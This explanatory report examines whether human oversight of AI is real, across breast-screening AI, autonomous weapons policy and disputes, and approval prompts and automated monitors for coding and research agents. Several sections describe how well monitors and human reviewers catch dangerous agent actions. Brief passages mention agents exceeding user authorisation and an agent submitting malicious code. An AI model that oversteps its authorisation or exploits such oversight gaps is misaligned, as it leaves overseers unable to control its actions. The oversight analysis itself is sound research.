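In the early analysis, the AI flagged 490 mammograms as extremely high risk, and the radiologists recalled 189 of those women, of whom 136 had cancer. If the screening programme had automatically recalled all 490, and none of the other 301 had cancer, false alarms in the AI group would have risen by about half, from 617 to 918. The radiologists therefore probably spared many women unnecessary tests, unless some of the 301 had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed.

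*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test that did measure the AI alone, using a different system, made by Google. On nearly 116,000 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, the AI found 54% of cancers and the first human reader 44%. These shares are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more cancers that appeared later. Of every 1,000 women without cancer, the AI would have recalled 57 and the human reader 48.

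The researchers then ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting. A radiologist who approves one result at a time would have trouble noticing such a change, because noticing it requires following the results across thousands of women.

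## Weapons and the use of force

Officials often answer fears of "killer robots" by saying that a human will decide when a weapon kills. When the US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, Wired ran the headline "Pentagon: A Human Will Always Decide When a Robot Kills You". The international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2012) questioned whether the policy was that clear.

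The current version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that this wording hasn't changed since 2012 and has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

The wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that "human judgment" here means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can assess an area, decide to send a weapon there and let it choose its own targets. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement does not mean that these systems operate with a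 human in the loop. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and other autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service matches these to humans in, on and out of the loop, much as Human Rights Watch did in 2012. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets itself, but an operator must select the ones it attacks. One selection can cover a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model.

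US policy allows all three. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military deploys them. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt if they attack objects and not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

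The directive also contains more concrete safeguards. The military must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask the operator for more input. This requirement is closer to a control than "appropriate levels of human judgment" is, because testers can check it by counting how often a weapon strays outside its area. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate.

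Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department of Defense for keeping the ambiguous wording when it revised the directive. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive applies only to the department, not to the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad.

### What makes human control meaningful

Many campaigners want a stricter standard called "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, began promoting the phrase in 2013. It gave governments that disagreed about technology a shared principle, but "meaningful" needs a definition as much as "appropriate" does, and its supporters have offered several:

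- Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed in 2016 that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users should have accurate information about the weapon, the situation and the intended result. People must be able to act in time, and someone must be accountable.
- Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2015 that operators should make informed, conscious decisions with enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. Designers must test the weapon, and operators must have the training to control it.
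- The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. It should also be possible to trace the result to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

None of these definitions necessarily requires a person to approve every strike. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a stretch of desert for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. The commander could meet Horowitz and Scharre's test by knowing that the area contains no civilians and that the drone reliably recognises radars. Moyes's test would also depend on whether the commander's information will still be accurate in the sixth hour. Under the philosophers' definition, an investigator would ask whether the drone would hold its fire if an ambulance parked beside a radar.

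The same drone might pass senior review under Directive 3000.09. The practical difference between "appropriate" and "meaningful" therefore depends on how much each standard limits the area, duration and targets of an attack, which the words alone don't specify.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members normally decide by consensus. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, uses a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have prohibited using weapons that operate without such judgement and control. The phrase also appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft.

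The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey then stated for the record that references to control and human judgment shouldn't be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Countries can therefore agree to the same text while intending to allow different weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted more specific limits. Before the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft ban on using autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. In a summary of the paper, it recommended two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule restricting the others to targets that are military by nature. An air-defence radar would qualify, but a civilian lorry carrying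 ammunition probably would not, since only its current use makes it a military target.

These limits apply to the weapon's targets and effects, so inspectors could check some of them without first agreeing on how much human judgment is enough. They also address a problem that supervision alone doesn't solve. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, said in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that an autonomous weapon may be unable to tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender.

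At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, countries agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement, and Washington had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

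### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A dispute followed over whether an AI company could limit how the military used its models. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's model, Claude, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the military's use of Claude, and officials worried that the company might try to block some operations.

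*Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article in the partisan magazine The New American, quotes a memo in which the Pentagon told officials to add language permitting "any lawful use" to AI contracts within 180 days. In the memo, the Pentagon also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

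Anthropic was willing to change its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in either but still wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that the company would not change its position.

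Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and attack of targets. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected to them because he thought today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", including for autonomous weapons. The contract language OpenAI published allows the department to use its technology for all lawful purposes. It bars the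 department from using the technology to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

| Position | What it would permit | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no fully autonomous weapons with today's AI | Intelligence analysis, planning, and suggesting targets for a person to select | Using Claude to select and attack targets with no human in the loop. Supervised autonomous weapons are less clear. |
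| The Pentagon: "any lawful use" | Anything that the law allows, including an autonomous weapon that has passed review | Unlawful uses |
| OpenAI: "human responsibility for the use of force" | On its own, an autonomous weapon for which a commander takes responsibility | A use of force for which no person is responsible |
| OpenAI's contract clause | Autonomous weapons where existing rules don't require human control | Independent direction of weapons where those rules do |

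A commander can be responsible for deploying a weapon without having the control needed to stop its next attack. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so OpenAI's clause adds little protection against autonomous weapons beyond existing policy. If the department relaxed its policy, the clause could protect even less, unless the contract holds the department to the earlier version.

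OpenAI also relied on a technical limit. It would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on weapons, and it argued that this would prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons. The limit is useful because a drone that has lost its connection can't use a model in a data centre. But a cloud model could still select targets and send them to a connected weapon.

### What the courts decided

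Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions on 9 March. It won one case and lost the other.

In August, a federal judge in California found the first designation unlawful. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

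The appeals court judged whether the department's view of the risk was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The department worried that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this worry reasonable even without any hostile intent on Anthropic's part, but the dissenting judge thought the law required such intent.

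Both rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier. They do not establish how much human control a weapon needs, and the appeals court's decision is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was wrong about the reliability of its models.

Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that companies can't keep safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to exclusion. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant it in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case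 Next?*

The two sides describe the dispute differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained in an interview on 20 November that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic defended in February. Michael said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", but the same article cites a CNBC report that the department had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

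Some members of Congress want the law to require human approval. MeriTalk describes a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would bar the Pentagon from using AI for lethal drone strikes without explicit human authorisation. Adam Schiff's bill would give a designated commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons. Such laws would close a gap left by the contracts, but a person could still give authorisation without checking the target.

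### Twenty seconds for a target

An Israeli system called Lavender is the best-known example of this problem. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used it to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, interviewed anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

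According to Abraham, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters.

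If the 90% figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would have been wrong. Checking every name would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. What the officers checked matters more than how long they spent. Checking the target's sex can reveal that a woman now has a suspect's phone, but not that the system has confused a fighter with a police officer, a civil defence worker or another man with the same name.

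The army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers had to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

The army's procedures and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, since the procedures describe what the rules required and the officers describe what some people did. The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, not a measured average. To judge the reviews, outsiders would need records of how long reviewers spent on each target, which evidence they opened, how many targets they rejected and how many of the names were wrong.

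If the officers are right, Lavender had a human in the loop throughout. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US military, but under its definitions a weapon can count as semi-autonomous when software suggests the targets and a person selects them. Anthropic's refusal to power fully autonomous weapons wouldn't clearly rule out such a system.

### When there is no time to approve

Missile defence is the best argument for letting a machine fire before a person approves. Suppose a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 900 metres per second. It will arrive in about 28 seconds. If ten arrive together and an operator needs five seconds to judge each, the judgments alone take 50 seconds.

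When a ship faces a fast or massed missile attack, a rule that a person must approve every shot could get the crew killed. It is more realistic to let the crew decide when to turn on the automatic defence, watch it and stop it if necessary. Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" follows this reasoning. The exemption excludes people as targets, which also makes the machine's task easier, because it doesn't have to recognise when someone is surrendering.

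In a 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated identification and attack can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. That is plausible for some weapons, since frightened and exhausted soldiers make mistakes too. But whether it is true of a particular weapon depends on how that weapon performs in the conditions where the military will use it.

The Patriot air-defence system shows how supervised automation can fail. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew could have held fire, but they believed a missile was coming towards them.

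According to a British Ministry of Defence summary of the investigation, several things made the mistake hard to catch:

- The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, when the threat from Iraq was much narrower.
- The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly probably wasn't working.
- The crew's training focused on recognising threats in general, and not on spotting false alarms.
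- The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had less information about what else was in the air.

The crew needed independent evidence, such as a message that a friendly aircraft was approaching. More time might not have helped if they had spent it looking at the same wrong classification. The investigators thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

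The next day, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but did not order them to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

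In the first case, the crew approved a wrong classification. In the second, a person took a step that in practice gave permission to fire, apparently without realising it. Operators can't use a formal power to veto an attack if they don't know it is about to happen.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system's designers expected. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missile attacks.

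Rare mistakes become a serious problem in those conditions. The panel estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were five million such observations, and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million, it would produce five false alarms alongside nine alarms for real missiles. More than a third of its missile alarms would then be false. A system that looked nearly perfect in testing could therefore mislead an operator who trusted every alarm.

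The panel also credited the Patriots with interceptions in nearly all of the nine attacks. It recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training, but it did not recommend requiring a person to approve every shot. A battery under heavy missile attack may need automatic fire, while one beneath a busy route for friendly aircraft may need a person to confirm each target.

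### Narrower promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to governments' reluctance to promise a human in the loop. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment to human control and involvement that year.

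In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no inspections to verify it, but both governments have a strong interest in not giving that decision to a machine. Human approval is also easier to promise for a nuclear launch than for every shot in missile defence, because nuclear launch decisions are extremely rare.

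The American promise covers more of the process than the joint statement with China. "Informing" a decision can include detecting an apparent attack and deciding whether the warning is real, which was Stanislav Petrov's job during the false alarm of 1983. Petrov didn't decide whether to launch Soviet missiles, so the wording that Biden and Xi agreed on would allow a computer to do his job as long as a human made the final decision.

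## General-purpose models and agents that ask for approval

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Many agents put a human in the loop with an approval prompt, a message that pauses the work until the user allows the next action. Nuclear launch decisions are rare enough for a person to make every one, but an agent may need dozens of decisions in an afternoon.

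Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is the best-documented example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which the agent needed approval for every change to a file and every command it ran on the computer. The process goes like this:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The agent chooses an action, and the software pauses before carrying it out.
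3. The user sees the proposed command, often with a short description of its purpose.
4. The user allows it once, allows all commands of that kind from then on, or refuses.
5. After a yes, the action takes effect and the agent moves on. After a no, the agent can try another way or wait for new instructions.

In principle, this is a strong form of human involvement. If the user always chooses "once", coverage of these actions is 100%. It is an involved interaction in Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, because the person answers many questions and each answer can change what happens next.

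Each approval prompt covers one action, but harm can come from several actions together. Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare a website for launch. The agent asks to copy some sample data into the site's folder, and 20 prompts later it asks to publish the folder. Both requests look reasonable. If the sample data contains real customers' addresses, publishing it is a serious mistake, but the user would have to remember the request to copy the data to notice the problem when asked to publish.

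Users may also rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Anthropic designed its automated checker for Claude Code not to see the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive one couldn't sway the result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker did worse in tests when it could read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. A user asked for approval can normally see both, but also knows better than any checker what they wanted.

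### How often users say yes

Nearly all the published figures on how people respond to approval prompts come from companies that sell agents, and most come from Anthropic. It first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

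Like an override rate, the acceptance rate alone can't show how carefully people check. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That suggests they read the plans. However, users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a routine command such as listing the files in a folder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

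The 97% also excludes actions for which the user has turned the prompt off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically.

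Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A user might create the rule to avoid having to approve harmless scripts, but the agent would then need approval for almost nothing.

Other users let the agent run and step in when they want to. Blockchain News reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that they had moved from being in the loop, where they checked each action, to being on the loop, where they intervened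 when something seemed unusual.

The rise in interruptions may reflect better supervision, but it may also result from turning off the approval prompts. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt. Without prompts, interrupting is the main way left to object, so interruptions could rise even if users noticed fewer mistakes. The Greek Courier (2026), which reposted part of the study, includes Anthropic's own caution that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the default to suit themselves.

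The findings may not apply to other kinds of work either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Programmers can often undo a bad edit, but office work includes actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

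### A dangerous command among the routine ones

A planted-error test gives better evidence of how closely people read the prompts. Through a research company, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured.

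They refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often each caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow from that:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

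The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate only slightly, from 89.0% for auto mode alone to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real files at risk, and they may have known less about which commands belonged in those projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. Even so, 13.6% is lower than the detection rates in the experiments with doctors and students, and the command was meant to be easy to spot. The detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

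Missed commands matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Without any check, about 9.5% of such tasks would include at least one dangerous action. A user who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions would reduce this to 8.3%, and a checker that caught 89% would reduce it to 1.1%.

Auto mode has performed worse in other tests. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic conceded at the time that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action before approving it.

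The company has also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, and an AI model graded the harm.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the person now handles exceptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* describes an Anthropic engineer who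 runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams.

### Can overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better-designed prompts won't be enough, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts with the agent's user, who is trying to get something done and is also supposed to authorise each step, judge whether it is correct and foresee its consequences. That requires keeping track of the plan, the agent's earlier actions and its current state, while text arrives faster than anyone can read it.

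People cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and their skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. The developer may use their approvals to train or evaluate the next version. If tired users readily approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training on those approvals will reward such plans, even if nobody intended it.

The evidence is uneven. The fall in detection during Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim about attention, but a tester who is careless after 50 prompts may be fully attentive again the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting harm comes mainly from studies of people who use automation or AI in their work, and from developers' own accounts. These sources suggest that handing over a task erodes skill, but they don't show that overseeing an agent erodes the skill of someone who still regularly does the task. Mitchell and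 colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility but don't test it.

Its proposed remedies fall into six groups:

- *Strategic friction:* users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky step.
- *Decision design:* the agent needs approval for fewer and more important actions, or presents a batch of related changes together.
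- *Behavioural monitoring:* the organisation looks for signs of inattention, such as reviews that take no longer when the work gets more complex, and plants known errors.
- *Training and exercises:* overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling:* they take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
- *Role design:* they have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving the output, and don't have targets that reward speed.

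Decision design seems the most promising approach for approval prompts. Removing the routine ones would leave reviewers more attention for the rest, and a batch review could show the copied customer data and the publication of the website side by side. But batch review only works for actions that can wait. Friction has a mixed record, since answering first didn't help the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

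Approval prompts have a weakness in role design because the person who must say yes or no also wants the task finished. In many software projects, a separate person, called a maintainer, decides which changes to accept. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, a human maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. One case can't give a detection rate, but it shows that human review of agents can work.

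Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that people will read them closely enough. They reject the hope that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, because it depends on advances nobody has demonstrated.

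Anthropic's experiment raises a different objection, that a machine may be better than a person at approving routine actions. The paper's remedies include automated checks, but only as a supplement to human review and only for properties that don't require judgement.

### Does checking take as long as doing?

Human review may have a more basic limit, which applies even when the reviewer is rested and skilled. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint on policing that has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that saving analysts' time conflicts with having them check the analysis. If an AI writes a long assessment of the intelligence on a suspect, the analyst can find an error in it only by already knowing the correct assessment or working it out. An analyst who already knows it didn't need the AI, and one who has to work it out is doing the job that the AI was supposed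 to save them.

The argument depends on how long checking takes. Let *D* be the time a person needs to do the task from scratch, *V* the time to check the AI's version, and *e* the share of the AI's versions that are wrong. If the reviewer finds every error and redoes those tasks, the AI saves time when:

**V + e·D < D**

Suppose the task takes 60 minutes and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. With a 15-minute check, the analyst spends 21 minutes on average and saves 39. With a 55-minute check, the average is 61 minutes, so the analyst would be faster without the AI. The preprint in effect claims that for open-ended analysis, *V* is close to *D*.

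For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 can take a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes less than a minute. If a mathematician writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step, however long the proof took to find. A person then only has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, although that can be difficult too. A capable person may still check an answer much faster than they could produce it, so being able to do a task doesn't make help with it redundant, as the preprint suggests.

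A software test suite is a less complete check. It can run in minutes, but it covers only the cases someone thought to test. The preprint cites a 2025 study in which code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

A similar gap can appear in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration in which nine agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a combined 800 hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Comparing those scores takes seconds, but an expert needs much longer to decide whether the agents' method is sound or would work on another problem.

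Police can check the statements in an AI summary much faster than they can check for omissions. Suppose an AI reduces a 200-page case file to 20 statements, each with a page reference. A detective could check the statements in 20 minutes, at a minute each, but would need almost seven hours to read the whole file at two minutes a page. The quick check can expose a false statement, but it won't reveal that the summary left out a witness who supports the suspect's alibi.

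The preprint is therefore persuasive about omissions and misplaced emphasis, but too sweeping about errors that a reviewer can trace to a source. It recommends that police forces stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers develop ways to test it on specific police tasks. The argument about checking supports this recommendation most strongly where officers would read a summary instead of the file, and less strongly where they would use AI to find a document and then read it themselves.

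Even a quick check can become the slowest part of the work when output grows. The Next Web reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If an agent cuts the time to write a change from five hours to five minutes, a 30-minute review that was a small part of the job becomes most of it.

### What "under human direction" covers

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how much of their AI research is now done by agents, and both emphasised the role of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

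OpenAI says people keep the decisions about what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. This is what the European Commission's expert group calls "human in command". It doesn't require a person to approve an agent's individual actions.

OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This is evidence of real involvement, but an intervention could be a correction, added information or a change of mind, and the figure doesn't measure errors that nobody noticed. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the agents' work people check.

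OpenAI's researchers can't be reading all of their agents' work closely. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who spent two hours a day on review would have one minute for every 12 minutes of agent work, and agents write faster than people read.

Anthropic uses a six-level scale of AI involvement, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI does large parts of a task "under close human direction" at AL3, and at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The company put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

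These definitions do not specify how many agents one person may supervise, or whether the supervisor reads the result before anyone uses it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Had people spent five seconds approving each decision, the work would have required nearly 9,000 full-time staff.

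Anthropic says that an automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases then go to humans.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a person reviews roughly one in every one to two million through this route. Because the review comes after the action, its coverage is zero.

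Anthropic's researchers also look at their own agents' work, which the 50 cases don't include. In a separate account of how its staff use Claude, Anthropic reports that most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and that the rest generally involved active supervision and validation. This suggests that much of the supervision is real, but the account relies on self-reports and doesn't measure how many errors staff find.

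OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions, which is close to one of the jobs OpenAI now reserves for people. OpenAI describes the intern as working under human "direction", but says the researcher will work under human "supervision".

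## Turning the phrase into a control that can be tested

Nevada's unemployment agency promises that a referee will sign off on every ruling its AI drafts. An inspector couldn't test that promise without knowing which mistakes the referee should catch and how many they may miss. The agency could answer both questions in a specification. This one is hypothetical, numbers included:

| Question | Specification |
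|---|---|
| Which failure does the review guard against? | A draft refuses or cuts benefits because it overlooks evidence that supports the worker's claim. |
| Which drafts does a person review? | Every draft that refuses or cuts benefits, before the agency sends it, and a random 5% of the rest. |
| Who reviews them? | A referee who has decided at least 200 appeals without AI and still decides one in ten that way. Their targets don't reward speed. |
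| What independent information do they have? | The hearing recording and all the documents. They write down a provisional outcome before they open the draft. |
| How much time do they have? | At least 30 minutes for each draft. If there aren't enough referees, the drafts wait. |
| What can they stop? | They can change the ruling or order a new hearing. They can also suspend the system until an engineer has investigated a fault. |
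| What do they record? | The provisional and final outcomes, the time taken, and a reason, even when they agree with the draft. |
| What result does the agency require? | Referees catch more than 95% of these omissions and wrongly change no more than 1% of correct drafts. |

The failure that the control is meant to catch determines most of its design. The referee is looking for overlooked evidence, so they need the whole file and enough time to read it. If the agency also worries about citations of the wrong law, it should specify a separate check. Software could compare each citation with the statute book, leaving the referee's half hour for the hearing record.

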